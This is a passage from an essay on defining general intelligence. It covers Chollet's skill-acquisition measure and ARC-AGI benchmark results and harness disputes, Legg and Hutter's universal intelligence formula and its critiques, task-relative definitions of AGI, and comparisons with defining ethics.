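The formula also gives an intelligence of 0 to the book of right answers, which gets the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's definition. The book contains every solution from the start, so its priors are 1. That leaves no solutions to write, so its difficulty is 0.

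Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given task. Not everyone accepts that the formula captures the whole everyday idea of intelligence, either. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficiency at acquiring skills "a manifestation of intelligence" but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The word "intelligence" also covers knowledge and good judgement, and a wise old judge who learns slowly would score badly on Chollet's scale.

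### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to approximate a measure of intelligence that he couldn't calculate. It consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next.

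To keep priors equal, the puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes simple notions of number and shape, and the ideas that objects persist, that they don't pass through one another, and that some of them pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or symbols that anyone would have to learn.

Machines failed to master the test for about five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made steps. The best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. Progress then came from reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300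 seconds each, compared with 30 for the first version. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Some of this skill may come from training on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that models have done this in enormous numbers, by accident or design. A company can ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the results millions of times over. The hidden puzzles are new, but they resemble the published ones closely enough for this to work. The foundation also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think knew the number code that ARC puzzles use for colours. Its instructions contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the test or the colours, but it wrote in its reasoning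 that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much they helped.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and has a handful of possible moves. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to find out what the moves do, work out what counts as winning and then win, through levels that combine everything learned so far. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation made the hidden ones different so that training on the public games would help less.

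The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves people typically need by the number the machine needs and squares the result. If people need 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for the level and a machine that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Blind trial and error scores close to zero. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up.

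The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Games that failed this standard went back to their developers for more work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent. Selection also partly explains machines' low initial scores, since the foundation aims for tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

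### From half a per cent to 99.9

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the semi-private set of 55 hidden games. The first published figures, which used a tougher human baseline, put the top score at 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that the top score then rose to 1.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and to 7.8 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two very different scores for OpenAI's newest model.

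| Model | Set-up | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

A news report in EconoTimes was still giving Astra's two scores as the current ones on 28 October 2026.

The set-up, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game. It shows the model each new grid, passes the model's moves to the game and determines what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the private reasoning behind earlier moves, and summarizes the record when it gets too long.

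OpenAI had complained about the foundation's harness in July. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this figure with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus 5's score came from the hidden games, which are harder.

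In September, many outlets made a worse comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two figures come from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large gain for models released within a few months of each other.

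### Where the system ends

Astra's reasoning setting had less effect on its score than the harness did. It scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The model was the same in both cases, so how intelligent Astra is depends on whether its memory counts as part of Astra.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment before. Playing under the Standard harness is more like playing with amnesia and a notepad. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. This view has some merit, because a flexible enough mind would learn to take good notes. The Standard harness is also better for comparing different companies' models.

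Some harnesses are harder to justify than a working memory. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it. The researchers had put their own strategies into the harness, which is the kind of built-in knowledge that Chollet warned about. In his response to OpenAI's complaint, he sensibly rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the developer reports them and their cost. This was a concession, since the foundation had said at the launch that its official scores would use no harness.

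Outsiders can't always tell which side of Chollet's line a harness falls on. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it in the company's own test, compared with 30.16 per cent officially. If the result holds for hidden games, much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 came from the set-up.

The scores also leave out part of Chollet's definition. They count moves in the game, which is one form of experience, but don't account for what the model learned beforehand. In 2019 Chollet wrote that people should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A language model has vastly more, and its developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since a preview in 2025. The Decoder describes a private test of puzzle games, called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated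 the hidden rules before making a move when a game used common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. That is what one would expect if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games, although nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Using fewer moves also doesn't necessarily mean spending less money. In the Provider Adapter, at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

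### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed human parity by the test's measure and calls its results a major milestone, but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 covers a small part of that. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and outside the games people often have to act without either. The foundation had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

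The foundation said this before any model came close, so it is hard to accuse it of changing its standard afterward. A machine that fails at games ordinary people can learn in a few minutes lacks some human ability, but a machine that succeeds may still lack others. The foundation treats each version of ARC-AGI as a measure of the remaining gap between machines and people, and plans to make a new version when machines close that gap. Its next tests may cover open-ended invention and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

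This policy is consistent, but it leaves open how many tests are enough. A machine would meet the foundation's definition when nobody could devise another task that people learn more efficiently than it does. Until then, each new version of the test depends on its designers' judgement about which of the remaining human advantages matter. Those advantages could include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or recognising a friend's mood, which a machine might still do badly after mastering every ARC game.

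## A formula that averages over all tasks, and the choice of weights

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to count every task so that they wouldn't have to choose among them. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but this doesn't specify the range. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned the definition into a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives each agent a single score. They wanted a measure that would apply to any machine and favour no culture or species. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score to explain how superhuman AI would differ from human-level AI.

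### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess.

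Rewards take the place of instructions. People can explain a goal to one another, but dogs understand explanations poorly, so trainers use treats. The goal is whatever produces the reward, so a full description of an environment includes what counts as success in it.

An agent's success in an environment, written *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has about 900 and the second 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want to decide how much more early rewards should count than later ones, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment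 then determines how much its early rewards count, and *V* is always between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so if they all had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter therefore needed a reason to give some environments more weight than others, and they used Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

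Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the expression 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 58 when *k* is 5. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

The simple explanation can be wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence, even if it sometimes fails. A measure of intelligence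 should therefore reward using Occam's razor on average, and it will if it gives simple environments more weight.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string of the same length almost always has a high *K*. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves it. This is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin once for each bit. A particular three-bit program comes up one time in 8, and a particular five-bit program one time in 32.

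### The formula and an example

The formula multiplies an agent's success in each environment by the environment's weight and adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all computable environments. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments. The shortest description of A takes 3 bits and that of B takes 5.

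| | Weight | Agent X's success | Agent Y's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Environment B | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.056** | **0.075** |

Y scores higher overall, although X is perfect in B and Y scores zero there. If we write the programs in another language, in which A takes 5 bits and B takes 3, X leads by 0.131 to 0.019, even though the agents and environments are the same. Y wins only if A has more than 2.5 times the weight of B, so B's program has to be at least two bits longer than A's. This is a toy case, but the full formula depends on the programming language in the same way.

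The formula gives plausible results in other simple cases, such as a very low score for the chess computer Deep Blue. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. A version that remembers the last two rounds scores higher because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons when a task requires it. A version that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which brings no reward, to get the reward for sliding down, while the others mostly stay at the bottom and collect a smaller reward.

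AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run it, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that a finite table of AIXI's first moves would score almost as well if later rewards counted for little. Such a table would be similar to the book of right answers but smaller, though nobody has a method for filling it in.

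Nobody knows how well people would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that we might not do much better than some machine-learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing what our senses deliver. *On the definition of intelligence*, a blog post defending the formula, infers that all animals are more intelligent than the Go program AlphaGo because they solve many problems. But describing any particular farmyard takes a very long program, so a hen's success there would add almost nothing to her score. Her rank would depend mostly on abstract games that short programs can describe and that no hen has played. The lack of a human score is also a problem for *From AGI to ASI*, which defines AGI as matching the median human and says that its exact score doesn't matter because the scale is continuous. Until somebody can estimate the median human's score, the scale can't show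 how far a machine is from it, though it may help to explain the idea.

### How much the language matters

The programming language in this argument is a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine alters *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it. For many purposes this difference is unimportant, such as when a translator adds 100 bits to the measurement of a million-bit file. But the weights are powers of 2, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

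Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter later proved that the effect can be very large. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button, and an environment gives no reward to any agent that starts this way and full reward forever to every other agent. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and divides the rest among all other environments. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

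A similar construction can bring any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, as close as we like to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Hutter's 2007 paper with Legg had listed objectivity among the measure's advantages.

Leike and Hutter call their reference machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one to measure intelligence, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. We could accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Some of the unnatural machines also come close to passing this test. On one of them, AIXI follows a prescribed routine because it expects to lose all reward otherwise, and departs from the routine only when it expects the routine to earn less than about 0.001. That machine needs only about ten extra bits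 to run programs written for the original machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the routine, so it is also short if the routine is simple. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the mathematical solution he sought does not exist.

These proofs don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank two real systems differently. But Leike and Hutter prove that when all computable environments count, even a very good agent can't beat a poor one in every environment. For any agent, some environment rewards the choice it makes when it first acts differently from its rival, and gives the rival nothing from then on. So if two agents ever get different results, each does better than the other somewhere, and either can rank first if the environments where it does better have enough weight.

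### Estimating a score that nobody can calculate

*K* is also uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, but no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Any program we find therefore gives only an upper limit for *K*.

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it to that of randomness. A sequence of digits is random if it has no pattern that would let us compress it. A sequence may pass every test we try and still have a pattern we missed. But we shouldn't define randomness as passing those tests, because someone could then construct a sequence with a pattern that passed them all. They think we should likewise define intelligence in the ideal way and look for better tests of it. Boring took the opposite approach and defined intelligence as what the tests test.

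Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and combining the results. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. One option is to replace *K* with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo did this in his C-Test, in which people or machines continue series of letters. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two simpler series and has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g. People's results on the test were plausible. Each question also has one answer that is much simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. But the C-Test measures only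 prediction, whereas the universal formula also measures how well an agent acts.

*K*'s dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem than its uncomputability. More computing power can improve an estimate of the score under a given reference machine, but we would still have to choose the machine.

### No free lunch

Some critics claim that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In a simple illustration of the idea, a teacher labels five of twenty objects "red" or "not red". If every way of sorting the other fifteen is equally likely, each unlabelled object is red in exactly half of the sortings. Any learner will then be right about half the time on average, even one who ignores the teacher. Wolpert and Macready similarly proved that no search method beats random search when performance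 is averaged equally over all possible problems.

The theorems depend on this equal weighting, which is a strange assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that it makes the sky as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after 1,000 years of blue. Equal weighting also means that most of the problems are close to pure noise, because few strings have much of a pattern to learn. A result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself.

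Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorems don't apply to their formula, because its weights are not equal. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods beat others on average when simpler problems have more weight, though the advantage is "somewhat limited".

The theorems still support the weaker conclusion that one agent can be better than another on average only under some assumption about which problems are likely. Occam's razor is one such assumption. The formula can't test it, because the weights already favour simple environments, so agents that expect simplicity will tend to do well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

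Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, so even if it is sound, it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the formula also assumes we can add up successes in different environments. A perfect score at guessing coin tosses and a perfect score at running a hospital both give a *V* of 1 only because Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1.

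### AGI relative to tasks and resources

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the weights part of the definition. Under this definition, anyone who calls a system AGI has to specify a family of tasks, a task distribution (how much weight each task carries), a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The system then has to meet nine requirements. One is breadth, which means reaching a chosen standard on all but a small share of the tasks, for example scoring at least 70 per cent on 95 per cent of them. The system must also learn new tasks within its budget, benefit from experience with other tasks, combine skills and cope with small changes to a task. Finally, it must pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and obey constraints. A bundle of narrow programs that share nothing would fail, because experience with one task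 wouldn't help with the next.

Majumdar's first result is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. His proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, and then on one it does badly. The result follows almost immediately from his definition, but the definition is useful because it requires people to state the distribution, which they usually leave out. He argues, for instance, that a forecast of when AGI will arrive has no formal meaning unless it specifies the tasks.

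He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being AGI, but his theorem requires a change larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, by weight, and a system fails on 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of the weight moves to tasks that it fails, its failure rate rises to at most 3 per cent and it still qualifies. Only a change of more than 4 percentage points could disqualify it. For a system that fails on 4.9 per cent, a change of slightly more than 0.1 points would be enough. So the fragility depends on the system's margin, which engineers can estimate and try to increase. Similarly, Majumdar's proof that no system can be robust against unrestricted changes to its tasks works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

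His warning still holds in practice, because the distribution of tasks often changes a lot. If a company chooses a system by its exam results and then uses it for office work, most of the tasks are different. Opus 5's uneven progress on ARC-AGI-3 and the Witness games suggests that even two sets of puzzle games can differ enough to matter.

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that AGI is undecidable, meaning that no computer program can correctly determine from every agent's description whether that agent is AGI. He infers that an AI can't reliably certify itself or its successors as AGI, and that any self-improvement plan that depends on such certification is ill-posed. His proof relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result about programs with no limit on their running time. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly identify which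 ones do in every case. One reason is that a program may run for a long time before it does anything, and we can't always tell whether it ever will.

But Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. If an agent has to answer within a million steps, an examiner can run it for a million steps and see what it does. With a finite list of tasks and a fixed budget, she could in principle check every task. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prove his claim about agents with budgets, and he would need a separate argument for infinite families of tasks.

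Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that is right about every possible program. The theorem also applies to the property of playing chess well, yet people could easily establish that Deep Blue played well. Similarly, an examiner can estimate a system's failure rate by testing it on a random sample of tasks, although agreeing on the distribution to sample from is hard. If the system fails ten of 1,000 tasks, she can be confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below 5 per cent.

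### Whose world, and which tasks

The natural reply is that the real world supplies the distribution of tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems we care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, are well suited to it. When the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. A machine can be general in a useful sense without doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate.

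This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, since our world is not random noise, but it doesn't determine the weights. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People in general are bad at chess, even though Magnus Carlsen is far better at it than most of us, and many animals do things we can't do well, such as navigating by echoes. We would look much less general if the weights favoured the tasks that bats do well.

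People's circumstances also differ within the real world. Suppose environment A in the earlier example is routine paperwork and B is emergency repairs. In an office where paperwork comes up three times as often as repairs, X scores 0.40 and Y scores 0.45. In a power station where the two are equally common, X scores 0.60 and Y scores 0.30.

The weights could also reflect something other than frequency, such as importance or wages. Emergency repairs may be rare but matter more than routine paperwork, and weighting tasks by wages would give a different result from weighting them by hours. The count also depends on how we divide the work. If we split "write a report" into ten tasks and leave "repair the pump" as one, writing gets ten times the weight. The distribution of tasks also changes as machines take over some of them, so weights based on last year's work may not fit next year's.

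The choice of weights can't change which of two systems ranks higher if one does at least as well as the other on every task and better on some that count. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, so no weighting of those domains could put GPT-4 ahead. This may be why people agree so easily that crows are more intelligent than earthworms, since a crow would do better at almost everything on a list that a person would write. Leike and Hutter's proof that every agent wins in some environment depends on including environments that nobody would put on such a list.

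When each system is better at some tasks, the weights determine which one scores higher. We could base the weights on how often each task comes up in a particular household or laboratory, which would make them facts about that place. But we would still need a reason to choose that place, and to count how often tasks come up rather than how much they matter. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't provide one, and Majumdar's definition leaves the user to choose the distribution.

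## How far defining intelligence resembles defining ethics

Anyone who has to weigh emergency repairs against routine paperwork faces the sort of choice that moral philosophers have argued about for centuries. A person who can either keep a promise or help a stranger also has to compare two things that share no common scale. It is tempting to conclude that defining general intelligence is as hard as defining ethics, but someone who says so could mean any of three things:

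- No short rule matches our verdicts about particular cases.
- Choosing between rules requires judgements about what is valuable.
- No further fact determines which rule is right.

Moral realists, who believe that there are facts about right and wrong, agree that choosing a moral rule requires judging what is valuable, but they think such judgements can be true. So anyone who uses the comparison with ethics to argue that no fact determines what intelligence is has to assume that moral realism is false.

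The claims also have different defenders. The philosopher John McDowell argued that no description captures what certain moral words apply to. Elizabeth Anderson, and later Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li, argued that researchers can't define or measure intelligence without relying on values. W. B. Gallie, writing about words such as "art" and "democracy", came closest to saying that no fact settles the matter. None of them defends all three claims about intelligence, so the full comparison combines their separate arguments.

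### Two formulas and their counterexamples

The best-known short rule in ethics is the classical utilitarian one, that we should do whatever produces the most total happiness. Its standard counterexamples look a lot like those to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

| Problem | Maximise total happiness | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Only results count | A surgeon should kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients | A robot that looks up every action in the book of right answers gets the top score |
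| One large amount can outweigh everything else | Robert Nozick's "utility monster" enjoys things so much that everybody else should give it all they have | A system that excels in one heavily weighted environment outranks one that does fairly well in all the others |
| Small amounts add up | Derek Parfit's vast population, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a smaller, happy one | A bundle of enough narrow programs outranks a versatile person |

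In Parfit's case, ten billion people with 100 units of happiness each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion people with one unit each have two trillion, so the formula ranks the larger population higher.

Pairing these cases is an inference, since the people who devised the moral examples were not writing about intelligence. But the pairs suggest a common cause. Both formulas add up results and leave out how they were obtained, while we judge people and minds partly by their methods.

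A defender of either formula can keep it and give up the intuitive judgment that conflicts with it. Some utilitarians accept that the surgeon should operate if nobody would ever find out, and Vastola is willing to call the book intelligent. Others make the rule longer. In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming people, and thought that no general rule determines which takes priority when they conflict. Lists of mental abilities, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, have the same gap.

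These failures don't prove that every short rule will fail. McDowell's argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out, is more general. If some description determined what is chaste, an outsider who didn't understand the sexual morality behind the word could learn that description and predict what insiders would call chaste in new cases. McDowell thought that she couldn't make those predictions from completely outside the insiders' point of view. Bernard Williams, who supported the argument, said that an anthropologist would at least have to imagine sharing that point of view.

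McDowell's argument about ethics is less convincing when applied to "intelligent". An examiner can use Binet's tests to predict fairly well which children their teachers call bright, even if she sees nothing admirable in being bright. Binet chose the tests partly because their results agreed with teachers' opinions, but a program could learn "chaste" in a similar way, from thousands of cases that insiders had labelled. If its predictions were good, McDowell would be wrong about what outsiders can do. The program's rule would still consist of a huge number of numerical settings, so nobody would have found a short rule.

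Intelligence also arguably has a short description, while morality does not. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes coming to see human intelligence and natural selection as examples of one process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Applying this idea doesn't require studying human brains. Human morality, by contrast, seems to depend on many accidents of our ancestors' lives. If life began on another planet, efficient problem-solvers would be more likely to appear than creatures with our ideas of fairness and betrayal. Crows and apes offer some support for this, since both are good at solving new problems although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago.

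This is a good reason to think there is something fairly simple in nature for scientists to study. But the simple description may not match how we use the word, since natural selection fits Yudkowsky's phrase and most people would not call it intelligent. Capital as Power's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2021) proposes an even shorter definition, "intelligence is computation", which matches our usage less well because it would include a program that only counts upwards forever.

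So no short rule has matched our judgments about either intelligence or ethics. But people can more easily accept a replacement definition for "intelligence". If a biologist's definition implies that natural selection is slightly intelligent, we can treat that as a technical usage, but we can't do the same when a moral theory implies that the surgeon should kill the visitor.

### "It scores highest, but is it intelligent?"

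In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for definitions of "good". If "good" meant "pleasant", Moore thought, asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people who understand both words can sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good. Moore expected the same kind of question to stay open for any definition, and concluded that "good" is indefinable.

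We can ask the same kind of question about intelligence. The robot with the book scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, but is it intelligent? Block and Vastola gave opposite answers about such devices, though both understood the word "intelligent". Boring could close the question by saying that he meant only tested intelligence, but then we could ask whether tested intelligence is intelligence.

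Moore's test is too strict, though. A child who can pick out circles may still wonder whether every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre, and the answer is yes. Similarly, people used the word "water" for centuries before they knew about hydrogen or oxygen, so they could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the concepts of water and H₂O can apply to the same stuff although neither contains the other. An open question therefore shows at most that a definition isn't obvious to people who know the word, not that the definition is false.

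This answers Moore's objection to definitions of intelligence, but the comparison with water creates a problem for machine intelligence. Chemists identified water with H₂O because samples from rivers, wells and rain share a structure that explains how they all behave. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid on another planet that looks and tastes like water but has a different structure, and said that it would not be water. If "intelligence" similarly refers to whatever happens inside human brains, then a machine that works differently isn't intelligent, however well it performs. Few people who build AI would accept this. We also compare the intelligence of crows and octopuses, whose brains are very different, which suggests that the word doesn't refer to one particular internal process.

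The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson offered a better model in 1998, in a theory of moral terms. He started with what nearly everybody believes about rightness, fairness and so on. For example, people believe that breaking a promise is usually wrong, and that those who think an act is right tend to want to do it. Together, these beliefs describe a role for each term. "Right" then refers to whatever property best fills its role, just as "the burglar" refers to whoever climbed through the window and took the silver, even before the police know who it was. Jackson expected people to revise their moral beliefs through argument, so he defined the roles by the beliefs that would survive. On this view, Moore's question seems open because the arguing isn't finished and the role is complicated.

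Applying Jackson's method to intelligence departs little from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl already held that a term like "intelligence" gets its meaning from its place in a theory. Its role would be defined by everyday beliefs, such as that intelligence helps people learn, that it helps most with unfamiliar problems, that it differs from knowledge and that crows have more of it than earthworms. Several properties fit this role about equally well, including efficient learning, accurate prediction and adaptation with limited resources. In people these tend to go together, so nobody has had to say which one the word refers to. Ethics has the same problem if people's moral beliefs never converge.

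### Describing and praising

The case for the claim about values starts with thick concepts, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate. A thin word such as "bad" conveys little besides disapproval. "Selfish" also conveys disapproval, but it applies only to people who put themselves ahead of others to some degree.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) applies the same idea to intelligence, along with health and open-mindedness. The paper discusses only the use of "intelligent" that comes in degrees, and sets aside its use to mark a kind of thing, as when people ask about intelligent life on other planets. Calling someone more intelligent in the first sense both describes her abilities and praises her.

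Psychologists could use "intelligent" purely as a description if praise is not part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Philippa Foot's argument that anyone who agrees that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect has to agree that it is rude, and so has to condemn it. Her critics replied that someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. Such a person would avoid the word "lewd" or say it in a special tone, which suggests that we can separate the disapproval from the description. The same may be true of the praise in "intelligent".

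We can call something intelligent without judging it morally, but we are still evaluating it. A detective may credit a burglar's plan as intelligent without approving of the burglary, much as we might call a knife good without approving of how its owner uses it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical values" very broadly, for any consideration about which actions or outcomes are more worth pursuing. In that sense, a committee that decides what a driving test should cover is making an ethical choice. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li may well be right that intelligence involves values of this kind, but this doesn't show that defining intelligence is as hard as working out when it is wrong to lie.

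### How values enter a test

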